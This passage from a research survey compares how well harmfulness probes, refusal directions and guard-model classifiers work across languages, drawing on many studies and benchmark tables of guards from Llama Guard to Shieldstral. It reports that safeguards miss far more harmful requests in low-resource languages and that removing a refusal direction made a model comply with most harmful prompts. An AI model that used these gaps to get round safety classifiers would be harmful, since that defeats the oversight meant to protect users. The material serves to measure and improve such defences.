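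Fertility explained part of the difference between tiers. After controlling for both chrF and fertility, the partial correlation between tier and the drop in AUROC fell to 0.28 in Qwen and 0.42 in Aya, and neither was statistically significant. But fertility wasn't a significant predictor either after controlling for tier and chrF. Fertility also doesn't easily explain Hindi's result, since Hindi had slightly higher fertility in Qwen than Amharic but its AUROC fell by only 0.069. Nine languages, only three of them low-resource, are too few to separate the effect of scarce training text from that of a poor tokenizer, especially since the two often occur together.

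### Missing, or somewhere else?

A probe trained in English can also fail in Amharic because the model represents harm differently in that language. Balani and Panda's method makes this hard to rule out, because they trained each probe on all 450 English prompts and then tested it on translations of the same prompts. With more activations than prompts, a probe can partly memorise individual prompts, and it would then do well wherever the model represents a translation much like the original. The drop in Amharic may therefore partly measure how much the model's representations of Amharic sentences differ from those of the English originals.

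Their English score also seems too high. Tsatsos tested XSTest probes on types of prompt left out of the probes' training, and got AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93 in English across four base models. Some of the difference between the two results could come from the choice of models and layers.

One way to find out whether a language has its own harm signal is to train a probe in that language. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) did this in 18 languages with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. It paired each of 385 harmful prompts with a harmless one of similar length and structure, such as a letter inciting violence with a letter encouraging peace. The probes' AUROC was at least 0.85 in the three higher language tiers, which included Hindi and Swahili. It fell in the lowest tier, and in Yoruba and Zulu it approached chance in the models' later layers.

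So a probe trained on Swahili does seem to find some harm signal. But these pairs are easier than XSTest's, because a probe can still learn to treat words like "violence" as signs of harm. That makes the result for Yoruba and Zulu worse than it first appears, because the probes did badly in the later layers despite having an easier task and examples in the right language.

Ifebi and colleagues also compared the activation patterns that their probes relied on in each language. The angle between the English pattern and those of the lowest-tier languages was 85° to 90°, which means the patterns were nearly unrelated. But the angle was 40° to 65° even for other high-resource languages, where English-trained probes work well, so part of it may be noise from fitting thousands of weights to a few hundred examples.

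Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found very little sharing. They worked with Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and native speakers corrected the translations. For each language, they took the difference between the average activations for harmful and safe prompts and measured how much of the English difference it reproduced:

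retained share = 100 × (r_en · r_lang) / (r_en · r_en)

Here r_en is the English difference and r_lang is the difference in the other language. A result of 100% would mean that harm moves the activations as far along the English direction as it does in English. The figure was below 10% for every combination of language and model except Swahili in Llama, where it was about 27%. It was negative in several cases, including Amharic in Llama, so harmful prompts there scored lower on average than safe ones.

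A low retained share doesn't by itself rule out good classification, because even a small shift can separate the classes if harmless prompts vary very little along the direction. But the negative figures conflict with Aziz and colleagues' finding that harmful prompts scored higher in the same languages and in similar models. The two groups used different prompts, and Aziz and colleagues built their direction from ten languages instead of English alone. Oppong and colleagues also warn that the tokenizer splits words into many small pieces, particularly in Amharic, which probably distorts their measurements.

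Their explanation is closer to Aziz and colleagues' than one would expect from the numbers. They think the models often understand a harmful request but don't connect it to what they learned about safety in English. In one case, Mistral answered a harmful request in fluent Swahili, so it had evidently understood the request. An English-trained probe would probably still miss such a request, because it detects the English pattern.

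In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova tested how far Qwen2.5-14B's English refusal mechanisms extend to other languages. The model complied with 5% of harmful prompts in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Adding the English refusal direction to the model's activations nearly eliminated compliance in Belarusian, but only reduced it to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik.

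Directions computed from the other languages were just as uneven. Removing the Belarusian direction made the model comply with 93% of harmful English prompts, but removing the Bashkir direction left English compliance at 6%. Belarusian is close to Russian, which may explain why the model treats it much more like a well-supported language.

Bashkir had a refusal signal resembling the English one, but it was strongest around layers 35 to 40, while Ivanova had taken the English direction from layer 30. In Tajik the signal peaked earlier, around layers 20 to 25. Balani and Panda chose their layer by its performance in English, so they could have missed signals that were strongest at other layers. However, Ivanova tested only one model and checked the machine translations using knowledge of related languages such as Russian and Farsi.

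### How far a new threshold can go

Even where the signal is good, a threshold that works on one set of prompts may not work on another. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on a stronger model's outputs. The successors' harmfulness directions had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

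The threshold transferred much less well. When Tsatsos set it to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another dataset, OR-Bench. Both datasets were in English, so the change of dataset caused the entire drop. At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench prompts that sounded harmful but weren't.

This weakens the case for fixing the threshold with a few examples. Thirty-two examples of each class may give a good threshold for similar prompts, but a new style of request can make it wrong again, in any language. Aziz and colleagues tested their classifiers on harmful prompts from two other collections, and the best classifier for Gemma had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts) of 93% on one and 90% on the other. But they reused the easy harmless prompts, so the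 test gives little evidence of how often the classifiers would wrongly flag sensitive but harmless questions.

The two readings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Aziz and colleagues claim only that a complete absence of harm information can't explain many of the failures. Balani and Panda's results are compatible with that, because their probe still did clearly better than chance on hard negatives in Swahili and Telugu. It could no longer make fine distinctions, but Aziz and colleagues didn't test for those.

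For high-resource languages and most mid-resource ones, calibration is probably the main problem, since the signal remains on the harder test. For the lowest-resource languages, the evidence for a degraded representation is stronger. English-trained probes did little better than chance on Amharic hard negatives in two models, and probes trained directly on Yoruba and Zulu also performed poorly. Swahili is in between: the signal is real, but an English-trained probe uses it poorly.

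How much a degraded signal matters depends on what users send. Most chatbot messages are ordinary and resemble Alpaca's instructions, so a recalibrated probe might do well on average even in Amharic. But its false positives would mainly affect people with legitimate questions about medicines, weapons in history or computer security.

A better base model could cure a representation failure, but a calibration failure could persist through any number of new ones.

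### The same question in newer models

Nearly all of these experiments used models released in 2024, such as Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, most with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The experiments show how recognition can fail, but not whether it fails less often than it used to. None of them compared an older and a newer base model on the same hard negatives in the same languages, which would be the most direct test.

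Kompella and Mahajan (2026) ran the closest test on newer models in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*. They used 100 harmful prompts, each paired with a matched harmless one, to study Sarvam-30B, a 2025 model built for English and Indian languages. In the middle layers, the harmfulness directions for Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with the English one. But the signal was weaker than in English, with the harmful and harmless averages at least a third closer together and a probe about 7 points less accurate.

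Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the gap in refusals arises after the model has recognised the harm, as it produces its answer. When they added the harmfulness direction at every step of the answer, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and only 4% of the harmless ones. This supports Aziz and colleagues' account for languages that Sarvam's developers had set out to cover, but it is weak evidence about languages that a base model has barely seen. Another 2025 model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, complied with 28% of harmful prompts in the Indian languages and 7% in English, so a newer base had not removed the gap in behaviour.

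*ACTR* (2026) also found that two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B, recognised risks while reasoning in English but still gave unsafe answers in other languages. Training Qwen to make its answers consistent with its reasoning cut the success rate of attacks in Swahili from 63% to 1%, although none of the training was in Swahili. This suggests that reasoning in English before giving a verdict could help a classifier, though each message would take longer to check.

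*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) offers a possible reason why models recognise harm across languages more reliably than they refuse it. In the Llama and Qwen models it studied, the internal features for harmless content were more closely tied to particular languages than those for harm. If this holds more widely, a classifier trained on English may be more likely to fail to recognise harmless content in a new language than harmful content.

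The split between ranking and calibration also appears outside safety. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. On Qwen3-4B, an English-trained probe had an average AUROC of 0.729 in nine other languages, compared with 0.758 for probes trained in each language. Training on all ten languages with the same total number of examples raised the average from 0.729 to 0.741.

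Li and colleagues tested probes on code-switched prompts, which mix languages within a single request, using models that included Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B, both from 2025. The probes scored near chance, and retraining the harmfulness probes on ten languages didn't help, with average AUROC falling by 0.006. The test was small, with 200 prompts per condition, but it suggests that coverage of individual languages doesn't automatically extend to mixtures of them.

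Behaviour still varies widely among the newest models. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested ten models in seven languages on harmful requests that they could answer directly or with a tool. Qwen3.5-27B gave no harmful direct answers in any language, but it gave some when it used the tool. Gemma 4 31B gave harmful direct answers in every language, at rates from 1.7% to 24.5%, with the highest in Igbo. Some smaller models also gave few harmful answers, partly because they couldn't understand the request or answer in its language. A low rate of harmful answers in a rare language can therefore reflect a weak model, and the rate may rise once a better base model understands the request.

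## Have newer guard models narrowed the gap between languages?

Most of the experiments on activations used general-purpose models from 2024. Guard models provide a longer record, because developers have released a new one every few months since late 2023, often on a newer base model. Several teams have run many of them on the same multilingual tests. The best guards have greatly narrowed the gap between languages. On one test of toxic language, a leading guard from 2024 scored 56 points lower in 30 less-covered languages than in English, while the best guard from 2025 scored 8 points lower. But some newer guards do worse outside English than older ones, and an operator can widen the gap again by changing a setting.

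### Guard models from 2023 to 2026

In this table, B stands for billions of parameters. "Multilingual" means the developers describe the guard that way or test it in many languages.

| Guard model | Date | Base model | Size | Stated languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | December 2023 | Llama 2 | 7B | English |
| Llama Guard 2 | April 2024 | Llama 3 | 8B | English |
| WildGuard | June 2024 | Mistral 7B | 7B | English |
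| Llama Guard 3 | July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | 8B | 8 |
| ShieldGemma | July 2024 | Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B, 27B | English |
| NemoGuard | 2025 | Llama 3.1 | 8B | English |
| PolyGuard | April 2025 | Qwen2.5, Ministral | 0.5B, 7B, 8B | 17 |
| Llama Guard 4 | April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 12B | Multilingual |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | 2025 | Llama 3.1 | 8B | 9 |
| Qwen3Guard | October 2025 | Qwen3 | 0.6B, 4B, 8B | 119 |
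| YuFeng-XGuard | January 2026 | — | 0.6B, 8B | — |
| Nemotron 3 Content Safety | March 2026 | Gemma 3 | 4B | Multilingual |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | June 2026 | Gemma 3 | 4B | Multilingual |
| HaloGuard 1.0 | July 2026 | Qwen3.5 | 0.8B, 4B | 46 |
| Shieldstral | August 2026 | Ministral 3 | 3B | Multilingual |

The gap started with the guards from 2023 and 2024, of which only Meta's Llama Guard 3 officially covered more than English. Multilingual guards became common in 2025. For example, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Content Safety* describes the company's earlier NemoGuard as English-only and its successor, Nemotron Safety Guard v3, as multilingual. NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* lists nine languages for v3, including Hindi, Arabic and Thai.

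New guards are sometimes built on older base models. NVIDIA used Llama 3.1 for both of those guards, then used Google's Gemma 3 for a guard it released in June 2026, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model*. Gemma 3 was 15 months old by then. Improvements in base models can therefore take a year or more to reach the guards.

The number of languages listed for a guard model is also a poor guide to its performance. Qwen3Guard has the longest list, with 119 languages and dialects, but its developers translated their safety data into only 15 additional languages. For the rest, it relies on abilities inherited from Qwen3 and on transfer from the languages in its safety training.

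Many of the available scores come from developers who compared their own guard model with its rivals. Developers have an incentive to choose tests that favor their own model, so a test that ranks it first is weaker evidence than one where it does poorly, or than a pattern among the rivals.

### Toxic language in 40 languages

In one of the widest comparisons, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Qwen's developers tested their guard and seven others on the prompts in RTP-LX, a test set for toxic language. They report F1 scores (from 0 to 100) for English and nine other major languages, and a single average for 30 more that had little coverage in Qwen3Guard's training.

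| Guard model | English | Average of 30 less-covered languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 93.9 | 37.5 | 56.4 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 76.1 | 58.2 | 17.9 |
| NemoGuard | 95.4 | 35.7 | 59.7 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.2 | 78.6 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, strict mode | 90.2 | 72.2 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, strict mode | 91.6 | 79.8 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 92.1 | 83.9 | 8.2 |

WildGuard was excellent in English and poor almost everywhere else, scoring only 17.3 in Arabic. PolyGuard, released ten months later, scored less than 3 points lower in English and more than doubled the average score in the 30 less-covered languages. Qwen3Guard 8B did better than PolyGuard on both measures, though by much less. Most of the narrowing between 2024 and late 2025 therefore came with PolyGuard, the first guard whose developers trained it for many languages. NemoGuard came out after WildGuard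 and was built on Llama 3.1, a multilingual model, but had an even wider gap, so a later release and a multilingual base are not enough to narrow it.

The relative gap has also narrowed, at least on average. An F1 score's shortfall from a perfect 100 is a rough measure of all errors, though it doesn't give a miss rate. WildGuard's shortfall was about ten times as large in the 30 languages as in English (62.5 against 6.1). PolyGuard's was 2.4 times as large, and Qwen3Guard 8B's was twice as large.

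The average may still hide very low scores in some languages. Even among the ten languages with their own scores, Qwen3Guard 8B ranged from 92.1 in English to 75.3 in Indonesian, a widely spoken language.

Larger models in the same family also had smaller gaps. From the 0.6B to the 8B version of Qwen3Guard, F1 rose by 1.9 points in English and 11.7 points in the 30 less-covered languages. From the 9B to the 27B version of ShieldGemma, it rose by 0.3 points in English and 6.6 in the other languages. Guards have to be fast and cheap to run, which favours small models, but an operator who tests only in English might conclude that the 0.6B Qwen3Guard is nearly as good as the 8B version and miss the larger drop in other languages.

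RTP-LX tests for abusive language, which is only part of what guards are meant to detect. *HaloGuard 1.0* leaves it out of its tests because that guard is meant to detect requests for dangerous help, not insults or hate speech. A narrower gap on RTP-LX is good evidence about abusive language, but it doesn't show that a guard has become equally good at recognising a request for malware in Swahili.

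### The same guard with a wider gap

Qwen3Guard classifies content as safe, controversial or unsafe. Operators can treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The two modes work like two threshold settings, and they produce very different gaps between languages.

| Qwen3Guard on RTP-LX prompts | Strict: English / 30 others | Strict: gap | Loose: English / 30 others | Loose: gap |
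|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 90.2 / 72.2 | 18.0 | 73.9 / 37.5 | 36.4 |
| 4B | 91.6 / 79.8 | 11.8 | 73.8 / 40.7 | 33.1 |
| 8B | 92.1 / 83.9 | 8.2 | 74.8 / 43.9 | 30.9 |

Qwen3Guard 8B in loose mode has a wider gap between languages than the 0.6B model in strict mode. Switching the 8B model from strict to loose widens the gap by 22.7 points, more than twice the reduction from scaling 0.6B to 8B in strict mode. That change is also far larger than the 4.4-point difference between Qwen3Guard 8B and PolyGuard, so a comparison between generations can depend as much on the setting as on the guard.

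Changing the mode lowers the result by 17.3 points in English and 40.0 points in the less-covered languages. Qwen3Guard probably labels more of the toxic prompts in those languages "controversial" instead of "unsafe". That would fit the downward shift in scores that Aziz and colleagues found in low-resource languages.

Strict mode has a drawback, which is that it flags more harmless content. On ToxicChat, an English test based on real conversations with a chatbot, Qwen3Guard 8B scored 82.8 in loose mode and 68.9 in strict mode. On OpenAI's English moderation test set, it scored 81.3 in loose mode and 68.8 in strict mode. Its developers explain that these two test sets apply more permissive standards than others. An operator with similar standards who chooses loose mode to avoid annoying English-speaking users would also get the 30.9-point gap.

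The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* calculates the guard's average using whichever of its two modes scored better on each test. An operator can't pick modes this way, because nobody knows in advance which standard will suit the next message. The report also gives only F1 scores for its multilingual tests, so it doesn't show how many harmless prompts strict mode blocks in each language.

An outside test found a similar effect in an older pair of guards. NVIDIA trained two versions of AegisGuard from Llama Guard 1, a permissive one that treats borderline content as safe and a defensive one that treats it as unsafe. Verma and colleagues used both as baselines for their probe. The permissive version's accuracy was 83.4% in high-resource languages and 59.1% in low-resource ones, a gap of 24.3 points. The defensive version's accuracy was 88.1% and 76.3%, a gap of 11.9 points. Many of the test sets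 contain only harmful prompts, so any extra false positives would have lowered the defensive version's accuracy only slightly.

### Four generations of Llama Guard

Meta's Llama Guard is the longest series of guard models from a single developer, and each generation is built on a different base model. The table combines three sets of tests, all run by people outside Meta. The first two rows give accuracy and the rest give F1.

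| Test | Llama Guard 1 | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verma and colleagues: high-resource languages | 69.9 | 75.3 | 82.2 | |
| Verma and colleagues: low-resource languages | 41.3 | 62.2 | 75.8 | |
| Qwen's developers: responses in English | | | 69.7 | 66.4 |
| Qwen's developers: responses in eight less-covered languages | | | 65.4 | 52.2 |
| TRACE: prompts in English | 39.6 | 69.3 | 73.1 | 69.1 |
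| TRACE: prompts in Chinese | 40.8 | 74.5 | 73.3 | 57.4 |

Over its first three generations, Llama Guard seems clearly to have inherited better language coverage from its base models. In Verma and colleagues' tests, the gap between high- and low-resource languages fell from 28.7 points to 13.1 and then 6.4, while accuracy rose in both groups. Llama Guard 2 officially supported only English, yet it improved by 21 points in low-resource languages and 5 in high-resource ones.

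The gains depended on the type of harm. On MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in ten languages, average accuracy rose from 39.3% with the first Llama Guard to 48.7% with the second and 66.9% with the third. On RTP-LX, which tests recognition of toxic language, it fell from 48.7% to 34.7% and then rose to 45.6%, so the third version was no better than the first.

The trend broke with Llama Guard 4, which Meta made by pruning Llama 4 Scout, a newer and much larger multimodal model. On the responses in PolyGuard's test set, its average F1 across 17 languages was 53.4, compared with 65.8 for Llama Guard 3. The English score fell by 3.3 points, but the average in the eight less-covered languages fell by 13.2, so the gap between English and those languages grew from 4.3 points to 14.2.

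Those figures come from Qwen's developers, who had a rival guard to promote, but a test by other researchers found a similar pattern. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guards on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. The harmful prompts covered nine kinds of risk and ten styles of attack, and the harmless ones came from real conversations with chatbots. Three large models labelled each prompt by majority vote. Llama Guard 3 scored about the same in both languages (73.09 in English and 73.30 in Chinese), while Llama Guard 4 scored lower in Chinese (57.40) than in English (69.13).

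Llama Guard 4 was the only one of the 18 guards that did worse on the Chinese prompts than on the English ones. This suggests the Chinese prompts were easier, or that a larger share of them were harmful, which would raise F1. If so, the 11.7-point drop understates its weakness in Chinese.

A test that uses the same items in both languages avoids this problem. Qwen's developers translated the responses in WildGuardTest, an English test set, into Chinese. Llama Guard 3's F1 fell from 69.5 in English to 66.8 in Chinese, and Llama Guard 4's fell from 66.4 to 54.1. Meta doesn't list Chinese as a supported language for either guard, but the older one performed much better in it.

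The newer base model did not widen language coverage, and the scores can't show why. The pruning may have removed some of the base model's knowledge of other languages, or the safety training may have put less weight on them.

On RTP-LX, however, Llama Guard 4 appears to have no gap. Its F1 score was lower in English (37.6) than its average in the 30 less-covered languages (42.7). Llama Guard 3 scored 50.0 in English and averaged 46.0 in the other languages. These small differences reflect weakness in every language. If everything Llama Guard 4 flagged in English was toxic, an F1 of 37.6 would mean that it caught only about 23% of the toxic prompts. Part of the weakness may come from Meta's definition of harm, which may leave out many of the insults that RTP-LX counts as toxic.

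A small gap between languages is therefore good news only when the English score is high. By that standard, several newer guards did well in Wu and colleagues' test. Qwen3Guard 8B scored 87.3 in English and 92.3 in Chinese, and PolyGuard 8B scored 90.6 and 93.2. The 8B guard from *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which gives reasons for its verdicts, scored 87.5 and 91.0.

But WildGuard, released in 2024 without official support for Chinese, also scored almost the same in both languages (86.3 and 86.7). On this test, the gap for Chinese had already closed by 2024, perhaps because ordinary conversations are easy to tell from attacks. Chinese is also one of the best-supported languages online, so these scores are weak evidence about Amharic or Yoruba.

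### The guards of late 2025 and 2026

Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* (August 4, 2026) presented a 3B guard model for text and images. The accompanying technical report, *Shieldstral* (2026), compares it with nine other text guards on RTP-LX and PolyGuard's test set combined. The table shows F1 on prompts for some of them. "Others" is an average that excludes English and nine other major languages.

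| Guard model | Date | English | Others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | June 2024 | 91.4 | 42.6 | 48.8 |
| PolyGuard 7B | April 2025 | 90.1 | 79.5 | 10.6 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | 2025 | 89.6 | 79.1 | 10.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | October 2025 | 87.7 | 82.3 | 5.4 |
| The December 2025 OmniGuard | December 2025 | 85.0 | 28.3 | 56.7 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | June 2026 | 88.7 | 83.7 | 5.0 |
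| Shieldstral | August 2026 | 91.4 | 68.7 | 22.7 |

The narrow gaps between languages that Mistral found for Nemotron 3.5 and gpt-oss-safeguard are more convincing because Mistral had no reason to flatter its rivals. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reasons at length before it answers, but Nemotron 3.5 did slightly better in the less-covered languages with its reasoning switched off and a fifth of the parameters. Nemotron 3.5's gap was also about half that of NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard v3 from 2025, which has twice as many parameters.

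Apart from WildGuard, the two guards with the widest gaps are both recent and multimodal. One of them, OmniGuard (December 2025), is a 7B guard for text, images, audio and video. It did even worse than WildGuard in the less-covered languages and also scored low in some well-supported ones, with 44.9 in Japanese and 36.1 in Korean. A guard can evidently accept many kinds of input and still detect harm in only a few languages.

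Shieldstral tied for the best English score but was nearly 11 points below PolyGuard in the less-covered languages. Its developers acknowledge that it is weak in Arabic, Indonesian and low-resource languages. They used a threshold of 0.5 for every language. A lower threshold might catch some of the prompts it missed in the weaker languages, but their report doesn't include AUROC, which could show how many.

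These gaps are approximate because not every language is in both test sets. PolyGuard's test set doesn't include Indonesian, for example, so the Indonesian scores come only from RTP-LX, while the English scores come from both. The comparison also averages Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes, which gives the model a gap of 17.6 points (85.6 and 68.0). That is close to the average of its two gaps on RTP-LX, so Mistral's results don't conflict with those of Qwen's developers, who chose different settings to report.

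F1 alone can hide how often a guard flags harmless prompts. Astroware, the developer of HaloGuard 1.0, reports both these false alarms and missed harmful prompts by language group. The results for separate groups look quite different from the overall results, which look like rapid progress. Overall, the version with 0.8 billion parameters scored 86.1 on PolyGuard's prompts in 17 languages, about the same as the 8-billion-parameter version of PolyGuard (86.0).

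| HaloGuard 1.0 | 0.8B: false positives | 0.8B: F1 | 4B: false positives | 4B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 87.1 | 16.1% | 90.3 |
| European and Hebrew | 16.2% | 89.8 | 12.7% | 91.6 |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 86.4 | 17.6% | 88.6 |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 85.9 | 17.8% | 88.2 |
| Indian | 68.5% | 66.2 | 60.7% | 67.0 |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 66.6 | 52.6% | 68.4 |

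For most language groups, there is hardly any gap with English. But the guard wrongly flagged more than half of harmless prompts in Indian and Southeast Asian languages, and the larger version improved less in these groups than in English. F1 rose by 0.8 points for the Indian group and 3.2 for English, widening the gap from 20.9 points to 23.3. The larger version's miss rate for harm also rose, from 5.8% to 9.3% in the Indian group and from 8.7% to 12.0% in the Southeast Asian group. Larger models have smaller gaps in Qwen3Guard, but these results show that this is not a general rule.

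The overall averages in *HaloGuard 1.0* match the group scores if the test covered the same 17 languages as PolyGuard's prompts. Those languages include only one Indian language, Hindi, and one Southeast Asian language, Thai, so the Indian and Southeast Asian scores probably each describe a single language. Neither language is obscure, and both were in the guard's training data.

Another 2026 guard did far better in Indian languages. *IndicGuard*, trained on English and ten Indian languages, had an average F1 of 0.879 on user messages in the Indian languages and 0.891 in English. For model responses, the figures were 0.884 and 0.894. These results suggest that a 20-point gap in these languages is avoidable, but they are also a developer's own and come from different test data, so they don't show how IndicGuard would do on PolyGuard's Hindi prompts.

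### Requests and answers

The gap is smaller when guards judge a model's answers instead of users' requests. On the answers in PolyGuard's test set, WildGuard scored 74.5 in English and averaged 58.8 in eight less-covered languages, according to Qwen's developers. PolyGuard scored 77.7 in English and averaged 74.9 in the other eight. Qwen3Guard 8B in loose mode scored 78.9 and 77.3, a gap of 1.6 points. The gap was similar in strict mode, at 1.4 points.

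Mistral's tests show the same contrast between prompts and answers. Shieldstral, which had a gap of 22.7 points on prompts, scored 88.4 on English answers and 88.5 on answers in the less-covered languages. Even the December 2025 OmniGuard scored 68.8 on those answers, compared with 28.3 on prompts. Language may matter less for answers because they are often longer than prompts and contain the harmful material itself, not just a hint of what the user wants.

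An operator that checks both requests and answers may therefore get more even protection across languages than the scores on prompts suggest. However, none of the eight less-covered languages in PolyGuard's set (Czech, Dutch, German, Hindi, Polish, Portuguese, Swedish and Thai) is low-resource. Checking answers also doesn't help people whose harmless questions a guard has already blocked.

### OpenAI's change of base

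OpenAI was early to move an existing classifier to a much stronger multimodal base model. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced a classifier built on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model released four months earlier, and offered it to outside developers. The classifier accepted images as well as text, and OpenAI said it was more accurate than its predecessor, especially in languages other than English.

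*Benchmarking the new moderation model from OpenAI*, a post by Portkey, which sells tools to AI developers, repeats OpenAI's figures. OpenAI reported a 42% improvement on its test of 40 languages, with the largest gains in Telugu (6.4 times), Bengali (5.6 times) and Marathi (4.6 times).

These multiples are hard to interpret without the underlying scores. On any scale that ends at 1, a score can grow 6.4-fold only if it starts at about 0.16 or below, so the old classifier must have been very weak in Telugu. The new score could be excellent or still mediocre. The figures also don't isolate the effect of GPT-4o, because some of the improvement may have come from better training data. According to OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers*, the company built the new classifier's training data from real traffic, expert labels and synthetic examples, in a process that repeatedly looks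 for useful new cases.

OpenAI has since changed how developers use the classifier more than what it is built on. Its developer guide now explains how to get moderation scores in the same request as an answer, and gives an example with a GPT-6.2 model. The guide also mentions a separate classifier for images of child sexual abuse. In another example, OpenAI pairs GPT-5.6 with omni-moderation-latest, the name it used in 2024. The page *openai moderation*, in the documentation of the software company Mozilla.ai, still describes the current version as derived from GPT-4o.

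Outside developers can therefore pair a 2026 model with a classifier whose base model dates from May 2024. OpenAI may use newer classifiers in its own products, but this one is unlikely to include what later base models learned about other languages.

Meanwhile, newer general-purpose models have become more consistent in their refusals across languages. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated the MultiJail test on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026, with 81,900 answers in ten languages. The original test had found many more unsafe answers in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. In the repeat, with Bengali, Swahili and Javanese as the low-resource languages, that difference had largely disappeared for frontier models and was only 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The test counts unsafe answers but not needless refusals, so some of these models may also refuse more harmless requests in those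 languages. Still, a classifier built on one of these models would probably start with a much better grasp of Swahili than one built on GPT-4o.

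## Is it the base model or the safety training data that narrows the gap?

A new guard model usually has both a newer base model and more safety data than its predecessors. On RTP-LX, the gap between English and less-covered languages was 44 points narrower for PolyGuard than for WildGuard. But WildGuard is Mistral 7B fine-tuned on 86,759 English samples, and PolyGuard is Qwen2.5 fine-tuned on 1.91 million samples in 17 languages, so we can't tell from the scores whether the base model or the data narrowed the gap more.

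If better base models narrow the coverage gap by themselves, it should keep shrinking in every language those models learn, but if narrowing it takes safety data, it will shrink only where a developer pays for that data.

To separate the effect of the base model from that of the safety data, a researcher could train classifiers on several generations of one base model family, keeping the model size, safety data and training recipe the same, and test them all in the same languages. None of the studies below did this, but several held either the base model or the data fixed. They suggest that safety data in a few varied languages is enough to keep a classifier from learning to recognize harm only in English. Beyond that, coverage seems to depend mostly on how well the base model handles each language.

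### Different data on the same base

*CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA built Nemotron Safety Guard v3 on Llama 3.1 8B, the same base model as the English-only NemoGuard. The researchers used Google Translate to translate NemoGuard's English dataset into Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Thai. Before translating, they had a language model replace culturally specific details, such as names and festivals, with local ones. They then translated each sample back into English and discarded it if an English guard's verdict had changed.

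NemoGuard averaged an F1 of 64.2 on a set of multilingual tests, and a version trained on plain translations averaged 81.7. The cultural rewriting raised the average to 82.8, and jailbreak examples and further filtering raised it to 84.2. Plain translation therefore accounted for 17.5 of the 20 points gained.

Joshi and colleagues also tested general-purpose models as guards, using only a prompt. One of them was Llama 3.1 8B, so we can compare three versions of the same base model. The table shows average F1 across nine languages, including English.

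| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompts | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| No safety fine-tuning | 77.6 | 78.5 |
| English-only safety data (NemoGuard) | 63.9 | 79.0 |
| Safety data in nine languages (Nemotron Safety Guard v3) | 85.2 | 85.5 |

On prompts, the English-only guard scored almost 14 points lower than its base model without safety fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 could already recognise much of the harm in other languages, and English-only training seems to have made that ability harder to use. The guard may have come to rely on features of English text, or its threshold may not suit other languages, and F1 can't show which.

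The multilingual data helped even without covering every language. Joshi and colleagues trained versions on two to 12 languages and tested each in 17. Adding Arabic and Japanese to English and Hindi raised average F1 on prompts by 5.2 points on their own test and 7.9 on PolyGuard's. Going from four languages to 12 added only 1.0 and 0.5 points.

That second step gave eight of the 17 test languages their own safety data for the first time. If scores in the other nine stayed the same, the new data raised scores in those eight by an average of only about 2 points on one test and 1 point on the other. In that case, a guard with safety data in four languages was nearly as good in Italian, Korean and Dutch as one trained on data in those languages. But all the test languages had plenty of text online, so the experiment provides little evidence about languages with less, such as Yoruba or Amharic.

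In Wu and colleagues' test, guards with the same base model but different safety data also got quite different results. Llama Guard 3 and Nemotron Safety Guard v3 both come from Llama 3.1 8B, but they scored 73.1 and 86.0 on prompts. Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard both come from Qwen3 8B, but Qwen3Guard had 1.19 million training samples and YuFeng-XGuard had 2.80 million. They did equally well on prompts, but YuFeng-XGuard scored 8.5 points higher at judging the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Wu and colleagues call this suggestive rather than causal, because label quality and training details also differed.

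### Different bases with the same data

*PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a base swap, because it fine-tuned three base models on the same 1.91 million samples. Two of them, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral AI's Ministral 8B, are similar in size and age but come from different companies. The third is a much smaller Qwen2.5. The table shows how many F1 points each guard lost between English and the other languages.

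| Test | Qwen2.5 7B | Ministral 8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTP-LX | 8.1 | 7.7 | 20.7 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 4.9 | 4.4 | 6.3 |
| MultiJail | 7.5 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
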